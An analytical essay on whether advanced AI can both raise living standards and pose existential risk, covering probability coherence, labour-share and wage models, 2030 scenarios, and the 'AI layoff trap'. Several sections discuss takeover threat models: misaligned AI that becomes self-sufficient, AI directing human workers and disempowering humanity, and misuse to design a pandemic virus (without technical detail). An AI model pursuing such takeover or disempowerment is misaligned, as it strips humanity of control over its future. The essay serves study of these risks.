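# Advanced AI, Living Standards and Existential Risk: Assessing Both Together

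## The two claims and how both can be true

Advanced AI is AI that can do a large share of the work people are now paid to do. Two claims about it are common. One is that it can raise living standards, partly by changing what work people do and what that work pays. The other is that it can end humanity or permanently take away humanity's control over its own future. Economists have mostly studied the first claim and AI safety researchers the second, using different models and vocabularies, so anyone who has to judge both needs to start with some shared terms.

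Living standards are what people can consume, and how long and how well they live. Most people today pay for what they consume with wages, but wages and living standards can diverge. The usual measure of how far is the labour share, which Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, defines as the wage times the number of people employed, divided by the economy's total output. The rest of the output goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software). Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. AI then triples output to 300 while the labour share falls from 60% to 30%. Workers now receive 90, which is 50% more than before. If the share had fallen to 10%, they would receive 30 and be half as well off as before, unless they owned some of the capital or the state passed some of the income from it on to them. A review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence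 on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), lists fast growth, rising wages and a collapsing labour share together as one possible result of very capable AI. The claim that "AI will be good for workers" therefore can't be assessed until we know which quantity it refers to, such as wages or the labour share.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent loss of control over its future. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, and an estimate of it means little unless it specifies a period and a kind of catastrophe. Much of the worry about AI concerns misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and what is good for people. Misalignment alone would not cause a catastrophe, because the system would also need the means to achieve its goals, so the discussion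 often focuses on transformative AI. The term usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Here it is used more strictly to mean AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people, so that firms could automate all work.

### Two public statements

The best-known public texts on these claims each address only one of them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention jobs, incomes or any benefit AI might bring.

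Economists issued a counterpart statement three years later, organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The four-sentence statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It names one risk, "large-scale job displacement", and one opportunity, "major gains in living standards". It does not mention extinction or loss of control. The organisers' comments have a similar focus. Agrawal, for example, contrasts AI that lifts living standards worldwide with AI that concentrates wealth,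 and in both futures humans survive and remain in control.

The omission does not amount to a denial. Bengio signed both texts. His separate comment on the 2026 one, quoted by the Associated Press (2026), was about market forces leaving most citizens behind, which does not imply that he had stopped worrying about extinction. Axios attributed the broad support to a text that was "tight and vague", and a vague text is weak evidence of what its signatories think about anything it omits.

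The loudest objections concerned steering. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution replied that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the letter, answered this kind of criticism by saying that the current pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. Another refusal, *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, complained that the letter did not even acknowledge economists' usual view that technological progress does more good than harm. These arguments are about jobs, incomes and regulation, and Cochrane's steam engine is a fair comparison for them. It does not help in assessing loss of control, because a steam engine has no goals.

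The research literature is similarly divided. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) sorts the economists' work into a strand on growth, wages and the labour share and a smaller strand that makes existential risk part of the decision about how fast to grow. The central model in the smaller strand, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, includes consumption per person but not wages.

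### Three things "consistent" can mean

Someone who asks whether the two claims are consistent might be asking whether both effects are possible, whether both could happen in the same history, or whether one person's probabilities for them are compatible. People confuse these questions, which have different answers.

It is easiest to grant that both effects are possible, because the arguments for them share the premise that a capable AI worker can be copied cheaply. Jones argues for fast growth in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. He explains that an AI researcher is a program, so a company can start a million copies and have a million researchers on a problem. The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* starts from a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and that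 costs far more to train than to run. It concludes that such systems could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and so win a conflict without being any cleverer than people are. A reader can reject either argument separately, but rejecting the shared premise weakens both.

Both effects can occur in the same history only if the gains come before the catastrophe. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, described that order in June 2015, six months before the company's public launch, when he told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there will be great ...". In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance per year of ending the world. After ten years people consume 2.7 times as much as at the start, and the accumulated chance of extinction is a little under 10%.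 After twenty years the figures are 7.4 times and 18%, and after forty they are 55 times and 33%. Jones says that he made up the 1%, so the numbers are not a forecast, but they show that a long boom and a large risk can coexist without people seeing any sign of the risk in the boom itself.

Catastrophe could also come without an economic boom first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, told fellow researcher Paul Christiano that he expected no great acceleration beforehand: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". On that view, the claim about catastrophe is true, but the claim about living standards is true only to a small extent.

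### Checking the probabilities

Suppose an assessor thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century. If it arrives, she gives lasting gains an 80% chance and existential catastrophe a 10% chance. To count as lasting, the gains must still exist at the end of the century, with people alive and free to enjoy them. Her overall probabilities are then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% for lasting gains and 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% for catastrophe. The table splits the catastrophes by whether a boom came first. All the numbers, including that split, are only illustrative.

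| Outcome by 2100 | If transformative AI arrives | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting gains | 80% | 40% |
| Large gains, then catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| Catastrophe with no large gains first | 2% | 1% |
| Neither large gains nor catastrophe | 10% | 5% |
| Transformative AI does not arrive | – | 50% |

The view is coherent, because the right-hand column adds up to 100% and no two outcomes overlap. Many confident statements fail that test. This one passes but may still be badly wrong.

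Now suppose someone gives a 95% chance of lasting gains and a 20% chance of extinction over the same century. These outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, but here they add up to 115%. At least one estimate has to change. Often the speaker meant large gains *at some point*, not lasting ones. A 95% chance of that is compatible with a 20% chance of extinction, but together they imply at least a 15% chance (95 + 20 − 100) that large gains come and extinction follows, which the speaker may not have realized.

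Comparisons between figures can also mislead when the figures rest on different assumptions or cover different periods. The assessor in the table could correctly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if transformative AI arrives, or at 5% without assuming that it does. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of two may therefore agree. Similarly, the probability of gains by 2040 and the probability of extinction by 2100 can add up to more than 100% without any error, because the periods differ.

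### Why the two probabilities move together

In the introduction to *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones writes that the two possibilities are correlated, however likely or unlikely each may be. In his view, the world where AI brings profound increases in living standards is the one that "seems most likely to pose existential risk". This is a judgement that he does not derive from his models or quantify, but the reason for it is plain enough, since both effects need very capable AI.

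The positive correlation between large gains and catastrophe is built into the table. Large gains happen at some point in 44% of the histories (40 + 4), and catastrophe occurs in 4 of those 44, or 9%. It occurs in only 1 of the other 56, or less than 2%. But among the histories where transformative AI arrives, the correlation is negative. Catastrophe occurs in 9% of those with large gains and 17% of those without, because an early catastrophe prevents the gains. The positive correlation comes entirely from the uncertainty about whether AI becomes transformative.

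Suppose a year of fast progress persuades the assessor that transformative AI is 80% likely rather than 50%. If her other opinions stay the same, her probability of lasting gains rises from 40% to 64%, and her probability of catastrophe from 5% to 8%. If she raises her forecast of gains but leaves catastrophe at 5%, she has cut her estimate of the risk of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives from 10% to about 6%, perhaps without noticing, and she needs a reason for that. A pessimist who treats each new model as further evidence of danger but never of growth needs a reason too.

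Jones has since qualified the remark. The main idea of his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is "weak links". Producing most valuable things takes many steps, and the steps that nobody has automated limit how much gets produced. In slides for a May 2026 talk of the same title, he estimates that unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of its output. But breaking one link can be enough to cause harm. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering and ordinary at everything else would add little to incomes, but a criminal could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Some harms therefore become possible before AI is good at nearly everything, which large income gains require. So the correlation probably holds across whole futures but is a poor guide to any given year, when the danger may be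 well ahead of the income gains.

### Wages need people, and takeover needs AI that can do without them

The problem is harder when the claim about living standards is about wages. Automation can raise wages because of weak links, the remaining tasks that limit output. If AI automates three quarters of a job's tasks, the wage can rise because output now depends on the other quarter. In 2016 Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they are paid more. Jones explains this by pointing out that reading scans is only one part of the job. When AI does all of a job's tasks, as when a self-driving car replaces a driver, the wage falls.

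AI takeover seems to need the opposite condition. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI joined to enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep growing its own population with no human labour, mental or physical. She thinks AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to drive humanity fully extinct. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that under present conditions an AI that killed everybody would also destroy itself, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts.

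The two claims therefore seem to describe different kinds of AI, since good wages depend on AI needing people and extinction comes from AI that can manage without them. It is contradictory to believe both that AI will always depend on human labour, which will keep wages high permanently, and that AI will wipe people out and carry on by itself. Most versions of the two claims avoid this contradiction, for several reasons.

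The simplest way both claims can be true is that they apply to different times. AI can depend on people in one decade and not in a later one, so it matters how long the dependence lasts. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes. He argues that robot joints wear out, robot hands are clumsy, and chip-factory workers have know-how that no textbook contains. If Lee is right, someone starting work today could spend a whole career in the period when AI depends on people, whereas on Cotra's view that period could end early in their career. The disagreement is mainly about robots and manufacturing, and it matters as much for forecasting wages as for forecasting extinction.

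High wages are also weak evidence that AI still depends on people. An AI system might be able to run mines and chip factories badly, at great expense and with constant breakdowns, but well enough to survive. Firms would still hire people for that work as long as people did it better or more cheaply. AI could therefore become self-sufficient, meaning able to manage without people if it had to, while wages are still high.

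Some catastrophes would leave people alive and working. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which AI makes all the decisions and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people, though he hoped people would not put up with it. Cotra imagined such a society might need only thousands of people. Lee thought it would need tens of millions, spread across all the places, such as mines and telephone poles, where machines can do only 99% of a job. Human labour would be indispensable in that world, but humanity would still have lost control of its future. Being indispensable would not guarantee workers good pay either, because that depends on their being free to refuse the work.

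Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if neither people nor AI survived it. AI Impacts grants that in a conflict between them "both sides could lose". Dependence on human labour gives a far-sighted AI a reason to keep people alive, but it does not stop a reckless AI or a person using AI as a weapon.

The claim about living standards could also be true if wages stop rising, since incomes could still grow. In the main scenario of the economists Korinek and Suh, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents alongside three others, wages collapse shortly before full automation, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. Whether people live well in such an economy depends on who owns the machines. AI would also depend least on people in this kind of economy, so high living standards that come from ownership would carry more takeover risk than those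 that come from high wages.

### What a one-sided position has to add

Many people accept only one of the claims, and they may be right to. But the two claims share a premise, so anyone who accepts only one needs a further claim to justify treating them differently, and an assessor can ask what it is.

Anyone who expects enormous gains and negligible risk already assumes that AI will be very capable. They also need a claim about alignment or control: that developers will be able to give such systems the right goals, or that people will be able to keep them in check whatever their goals are. Jones's slides quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how to "retain power over entities more powerful than us, forever". There may be a good answer, but the historical record of technology raising incomes doesn't provide one, because it is evidence about the gains rather than the risk.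 A person can also expect low risk because they expect less of AI altogether, as in the modest-growth scenario that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* takes from Acemoglu's work. That view is coherent, but it means giving up most of the promised rise in living standards.

Misuse is the easiest way to explain how AI could cause a catastrophe without having large economic effects first. One of Jones's examples is a person who uses a near-future chatbot to design a virus that is deadlier than Ebola and causes no symptoms for three months. This would not require misalignment, robots or an earlier economic boom. The example leaves open whether such an attack could cause extinction or only a terrible pandemic.

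Yudkowsky's sudden ending has a different gap, which is how the AI would keep running without people. If the economy is still growing at 5% a year, people are presumably still running the power stations, and an AI that killed everyone would lose its electricity. It would need a way to sustain itself that doesn't depend on ordinary automation. Cotra describes one possibility, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work towards tiny self-replicating machines, partly biological, that do the job of an industrial base. She finds it hard to assign this a very low probability. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. Someone who puts most of their probability on catastrophe without a boom is relying heavily on a technology nobody has built, unless they are thinking mainly of misuse.

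### Are economic crisis and existential risk independent?

Chen's March 2026 paper, the source of the labour share definition above, is a stress test in the banking sense. Chen works out what would happen if AI displaced well-paid workers so fast that spending fell, firms cut costs by automating more, and the losses spread to mortgages and private lending. In a footnote, Chen calls this risk and existential risk "logically independent", because such a crisis could happen without a loss of control, and vice versa.

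This is correct as a point of logic. Two events are logically independent if neither implies the other or rules it out, so it is enough to find a possible history for each of the four combinations. Chen describes a crash in spending under AI that stays obedient, and Yudkowsky describes a sudden catastrophe with no crisis before it. A crash followed some years later by loss of control is also logically possible, as is modest growth with no disaster of any kind.

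It would be a mistake to read "independent" in the statistical sense and multiply two separately estimated probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI capability grows very fast. If it does, there is a 40% chance of a financial crisis and a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe; if it doesn't, neither happens. The overall probabilities are 20% and 5%, which multiply to 1%, but the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%, even if the crisis itself has no effect on the risk of catastrophe. In Chen's model, fast capability growth turns a manageable decline in the labour share into a runaway one, and safety researchers worry about the same speed. A crisis might well affect the risk of catastrophe too, by cutting off investment in AI or by hastening gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles.

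The independence also depends on an assumption about how much AI can do. Chen assumes that 40% to 80% of tasks can be automated even in the long run, and that incomplete adoption lowers the effective ceiling to about half. AI cannot be self-sufficient in an economy that needs people for half its tasks, so the model excludes that form of catastrophe from the start. Yet in the model's most severe regime, the labour share falls to zero in finite time unless governments intervene, which is hard to reconcile with people still doing half the work. If nearly all income did go to AI, the more likely explanation would be that automation had exceeded the ceiling, and the crisis would then be happening in an economy where AI might manage without people.

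## Modelling wages and jobs while people still do part of the work

As long as AI can't do everything, what people earn depends on which tasks remain for them and how much those tasks are worth. Economists study this with a task-based model, in which firms produce output from many tasks and give each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to work out what different rates of AI progress would mean for American wages and jobs by 2030. Its co-author Charles Jones also wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*, but this model includes wages and omits extinction.

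### From tasks to wages

If a law firm pays $100 in wages for each contract review and an AI system can do the same review for $70, the firm will switch to AI. It would switch back if lawyers' pay fell enough to bring a human review below $70, so the division of work depends on wages and the price of capital as well as on what AI can do.

Of the $100, $70 now goes to the owners of the AI and its computers and, if law firms compete, $30 goes to clients as a lower price. Economists call the loss of work "displacement" and the $30 saving the "productivity gain". Clients can spend their $30 on other things, some of which people make. Automation may also create new work, such as checking the AI's reviews. Economists call this "reinstatement".

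If the AI cost $99 instead of $70, lawyers would still lose $100 of work, but clients would save only $1. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and it is the kind most likely to lower wages.

How much pay rises for the work people still do depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. At that value, when a task gets 10% cheaper, buyers want only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it and more on everything else. Cheap contract reviews leave clients with more money for building work, and builders' pay rises. This is how Jones's "weak links" enter the calculation. But published estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above 1, and above 1 the effect reverses, because buyers spend more on the tasks AI has made cheaper and less on everything else.

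Whatever the elasticity, labour income by definition equals the labour share times output. If the share falls from 60% to 45%, output has to be 33% higher for workers as a group to earn as much as before. This identity doesn't explain why pay changes, but it can be used to check forecasts for consistency, because forecasts of output and the labour share together imply a forecast of total pay.

In this model, whether wages rise or fall depends largely on how fast the economy can add capital, including the computers, data centres and power that AI needs. If investors can supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged rental price, the whole productivity gain goes to workers, and the average wage rises no matter how many tasks AI takes over. If capital arrives slowly, its owners can charge more. Because labour earns 60% of income and capital 40%, each 1% rise in the rental price lowers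 the wage by about two thirds of 1%.

Korinek and colleagues derive an approximate condition for the average wage to rise:

ε > [s_K − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ))] / s_L

Here ε is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its rental price rises by 1%. The labour share s_L is 0.6, the capital share s_K is 0.4, and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5. The fraction of its work that AI does alone, rather than by helping a worker, is ψ. The number of new human tasks per automated task is ρ, and a is the cost saving per task, in logarithms.

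With ψ = 0.75, ρ = 0.25 and a saving of 36% (a = 0.45), the right-hand side is about 1.3. The team puts ε at 3, above that threshold, so the wage rises. If the saving is only about 10% (a = 0.1), the threshold is 8.6 and the wage falls. Workers therefore do better with AI that is very good at the tasks it takes over than with AI that is barely worth switching to.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (circulated in 2024, published in 2025). He used Hulten's theorem, a standard result for small changes, under which the economy's productivity rises by the share of production that gets cheaper times the average saving on it. He expected AI to affect about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their value, within ten years and to make them about 14.4% cheaper. Productivity would then be roughly 0.7% higher after ten years (0.046 × 0.144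 = 0.0066), a gain of less than 0.1% a year.

Later work has mostly kept this kind of calculation and changed the inputs. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does 4% of the work that people used to do, the saving is 0.30 in logarithms, and labour makes up 60% of costs. The product, 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.30, is again about 0.7%, but the economy reaches it by 2030 rather than in the mid-2030s. OECD economists also produced estimates close to Acemoglu's. In 2023, Briggs and Kodnani expected a much larger effect, with AI adding about 1.5 percentage points to labour productivity growth every year.

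The disagreement is about how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it for them and how much it saves. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of the economy's work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. Acemoglu's 4.6% is still possible on those figures, but adoption would have to slow down a lot. The saving is harder to estimate. Korinek and colleagues start from 0.30 to 0.45, based on field trials and leading firms, whereas another estimate, based on people's conversations with the AI model Claude, is 1.6, which would mean cutting the cost of a task by 80%.

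Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out faster scientific progress, but including it makes surprisingly little difference by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would otherwise have been, because research still needs physical work and a bigger research budget takes decades to produce results. However, they leave out much of the feedback in which AI research produces better AI, and say their figure is probably a lower bound. Acemoglu's number is still useful as a low case, but it is out of date as a forecast, because in 2024 the evidence on AI at work came from much weaker systems.

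### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues divide workers into a cognitive group (management, professional, sales and office jobs, 62.4% of employment) and everyone else, and assume that AI affects only the cognitive group. Workers who lose cognitive jobs mostly have to look for work outside the group, where they search at a disadvantage because a software engineer, for example, can't quickly become an electrician. Wages for cognitive jobs also adjust slowly, each year closing half of the gap between their current level and the level at which the whole group could find work.

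The starting values come from data on the American labour market and on AI use in mid-2026. But the 2030 values are assumptions, and the team attaches no probabilities to them. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude, published the paper, and the paper's measure of what AI can do today comes from people's use of Claude at work.

| In 2030, compared with no AI unless stated | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
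|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's labour tasks that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
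| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Despite the paper's title, even the extreme scenario is far from transformative AI in the strict sense, because people still do most of the work.

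The most surprising row is total labour income, which is almost the same in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, even though the gain in GDP is twenty times as large. In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher but the labour share falls to three quarters of its old level, so labour income ends up about where it would have been without AI (1.32 × 0.75 = 0.99). The less rounded figures, 1.324 × 45.2/60, give a fall of 0.3%, whereas the paper's table shows a rise of 0.5%. The difference is too large to be rounding, though it doesn't affect any important conclusion. A likely reason is that cognitive employers in the model can briefly pay staff more than they produce, which according to the appendix amounts to at most half a percent of GDP.

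The paper also gives a 9.7% rise in the average wage among people who still have jobs. But employment falls from 96.2% to 88.1% of the labour force, so total pay rises by only 0.5% (1.097 × 88.1/96.2 ≈ 1.005).

Although the total is flat, a great deal of income shifts from cognitive workers to everyone else. Cognitive workers have 21.5% fewer jobs at 11.5% lower pay, so the group's total pay falls by 31%. The 11.5% is relative to a path on which wages would have grown, so cognitive pay per job ends up roughly 6% lower than in mid-2026. Everyone else earns about a third more per job, because demand for work AI can't do rises as the economy gets richer and few people can move into that work quickly. About 13% of the whole labour force moves out of cognitive jobs. Only about 5% of the labour force finds other work by 2030, and the other 8% adds to unemployment.

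Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. The team calculates that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' incomes and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They doubt such a transfer would happen by itself, since compensation mostly didn't happen when Chinese imports displaced American factory workers.

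### How much the results depend on wages and capital

In the extreme scenario, AI can either sharply lower cognitive workers' pay or leave many of them unemployed, depending on how quickly wages adjust. If wages adjust immediately, they fall 42% below the no-AI path, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages are very rigid, they end up 2.8% above that path, but cognitive unemployment reaches 24%. Forecasters with the same view of AI may therefore predict different outcomes because they disagree about how quickly employers cut pay.

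The supply of capital matters even more for the average wage. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.2% below the no-AI path if ε is 1 instead of 3, and 30% above it if capital is unlimited. Korinek and colleagues also model a harsher case that combines slow capital with the substantial scenario's AI and the extreme scenario's disruption. GDP still rises by 7.2%, but labour income falls by 4.3% of no-AI GDP, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the economy's gain.

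An ε of 3 may be too generous for the extreme scenario, where the capital stock is 56% above its no-AI level. Without AI, the capital stock would be worth about 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP. Investors have to put nearly all of it in place in three and a half years, which takes more than half of GDP every year on top of ordinary investment. The team grants that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but defends it on the grounds that investors around the world finance computing capacity and builders can finish it in a year or two. The sums are still enormous. With ε at 1, the scenario still needs more than a year's GDP in extra capital, and it has lower wages and a smaller boom.

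Some of the omissions also make the results look better for workers. Anyone who changes occupation in the model immediately earns the new group's full wage, whereas displaced workers typically take a pay cut of 10% to 20%. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why the team stops at 2030. If robots could also do the electrician's job, the 34% raise for everyone outside cognitive work would shrink or disappear. Timothy B. Lee thinks such robots are a long way off, but Ajeya Cotra thinks they could arrive within a decade. The scenarios also leave out catastrophic risk.

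### What the public and the forecasters expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Korinek and colleagues. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Of the respondents, 24% thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product, and 52% expected that by 2030 it would be able to run a small online business with no employees. People were split on the Nobel-level discovery, which 39% expected by 2030 and 40% said would never happen.

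Respondents were not asked about GDP, so the team fed each person's answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, GDP was between 3% and 19% above the no-AI path.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 3,259 people answered all five items needed for the calculation, partly because the survey asked some respondents about 2027 instead of 2030. For anything the survey didn't cover, such as the supply of capital, the team used the substantial scenario's own values. The result also depends on how the question is worded. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks, which the team converts into 71% of cognitive work. But when the survey asked people in cognitive jobs about their own working hours, the median answer was 27%. Using that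 figure would put AI's reach below that of the modest scenario.

In a 2026 study reported by Futurism, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). All three groups expected significant progress in AI and agreed that faster progress would mean lower employment.

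The economists gave a 47% chance to moderate progress by 2030, meaning AI that can operate semi-autonomous laboratories, write good novels and finish complex projects under supervision. They gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI does years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive. The remaining 39% was for slower progress.

In the rapid case, the economists expected 59.3% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2030, compared with 61.9% now. This seems a small drop for AI that could run a company. They may expect firms to adopt it slowly, or expect plenty of work to remain that it can't do. The labour force also includes unemployed people who are looking for work, so job losses could be far larger than the drop in participation. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment triples even though participation is held fixed. The economists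 also expected wealth in the rapid case to be much more unequal than it is today, though not unrecognisably so.

### When laid-off workers stop buying

Automation might also hurt nearly everyone because workers are customers, and firms that lay them off may lose sales. Korinek and colleagues leave out this effect. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that it will lead competing firms to automate too much, even if all of them see the problem coming.

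Their model has an industry with several identical firms. Suppose a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.30, so a firm saves 0.70 on each task it automates. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's goods. Each automated task then reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. The firms share sales equally, so if there are seven, the one that automates loses 0.05 and its rivals lose the other 0.30 between them.

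Each further task is harder for a firm to automate. If the cost of fitting AI to the next task equals the fraction of tasks already automated, each firm stops at 0.70 − 0.05 = 65%. Together, firms would make the most profit by stopping at 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%. Compared with no automation, owners gain 0.061 per task at 35% automation but only 0.016 at 65%. Workers keep about 75% of their original income at 35% automation and about 55% at 65%. With a very large number of firms, the industry automates 70% of tasks, twice the profit-maximising rate, and owners gain nothing.

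Foresight doesn't prevent this, because a firm that holds back gives up its own savings and still suffers from its rivals' layoffs. An agreement to hold back fails because every member gains by breaking it. In general, the excess automation is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where ℓ is the sales lost per automated task, N is the number of firms and k measures how fast integration gets harder. A monopolist has no excess because it has no rivals to bear any of the loss. More productive AI increases the excess, because each firm also automates to win customers from the others, and these gains cancel out.

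According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a universal basic income supports spending, and a tax on profits can pay for it, but neither changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. Retraining helps if it restores lost pay, and giving workers a share of profits helps somewhat. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose (0.30 in the example), closes the gap fully.

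The weak point in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument is that they measure welfare by adding up wages and profits in money, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. In their basic model, each firm produces the same amount however much it automates, and the price falls until everything sells, so "lost demand" means lower prices rather than unsold goods. They acknowledge, when discussing more productive AI, that their measure understates the gains in real consumption. They have therefore shown that workers and owners can both lose money income, but not that both can consume less, which is what matters for living standards.

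The result also depends on how owners spend their profits. In the basic model, they spend nothing on the industry's goods. If they spent half of their profits there, each of the seven firms in the example would stop at about 61% instead of 65%, still far above the 35% that would maximise their joint profit. The gap closes only as the fraction they spend approaches 100%. Owners won't spend that much in one industry, but across a whole economy they either spend their income or save it, and much of what they save pays for new buildings and machines. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that modelling a single industry understates the danger, because laid-off workers cut their spending in every industry. That is true, but owners also spend their profits across all industries.

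The share of lost pay that is replaced probably matters most. At 100% the trap disappears, and above 100% firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect less than 100%, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses. But total demand depends on what all workers earn. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, higher pay in other jobs makes up for nearly everything that cognitive workers lose, so workers' total spending would hardly change. Total pay does fall in their version with slow capital and heavy disruption, so the trap could operate there.

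Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits during large-scale layoffs, since cheaper technology normally raises profits. They say that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce this pattern, and they present the trap as a vulnerability, not an explanation of current events.

The stress test by Chen follows a similar loop over time, but new human tasks counteract it, and if they appear quickly enough the labour share holds up. Well-paid office workers matter so much in the test because the top fifth of American earners account for 47% to 65% of consumer spending and have the jobs most exposed to AI. The runaway fall in the labour share results partly from an assumption, which nobody can yet check, that new tasks can't appear as fast as AI's abilities grow.

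A rough calculation suggests that demand might run short when the building boom ends. Chen assumes that the fractions people spend out of labour income and capital income add up to 100%. If those fractions are 80% and 20%, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 45% cuts consumption from 56% of output to 47%. If output is 32% higher, as in the extreme scenario, people still consume 11% more than they would have without AI. But somebody has to buy the 9% of output that consumers no longer buy, or firms will stop producing it. While investors are adding two years' worth of GDP in new capital, their spending fills this gap, and the economy is more likely to run short of workers and materials than of customers. When the boom ends, investment falls because firms have already automated much of the work and no longer need so many new data centres.

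## Modelling incomes once machines can do all the work

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, people still do 70% of the work, and pay for work outside the office rises because too few people are available to do it. Full automation would end that shortage. Economists who model this stage mostly write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. Transformative AI, in the strict sense used here, does every task better than a person. AGI is a weaker condition because people might still do some tasks more cheaply.

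### How people turn from complements into substitutes

The economist Jakub Growiec and his co-authors describe production with two inputs, Y = F(X, S). Hardware (X) is anything that does physical actions, such as machines and human muscles. Software (S) is anything that decides which actions to take, such as human thinking and computer programs. Neither is much use without the other, so the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. But a program that can do a piece of thinking replaces the person who used to do it.

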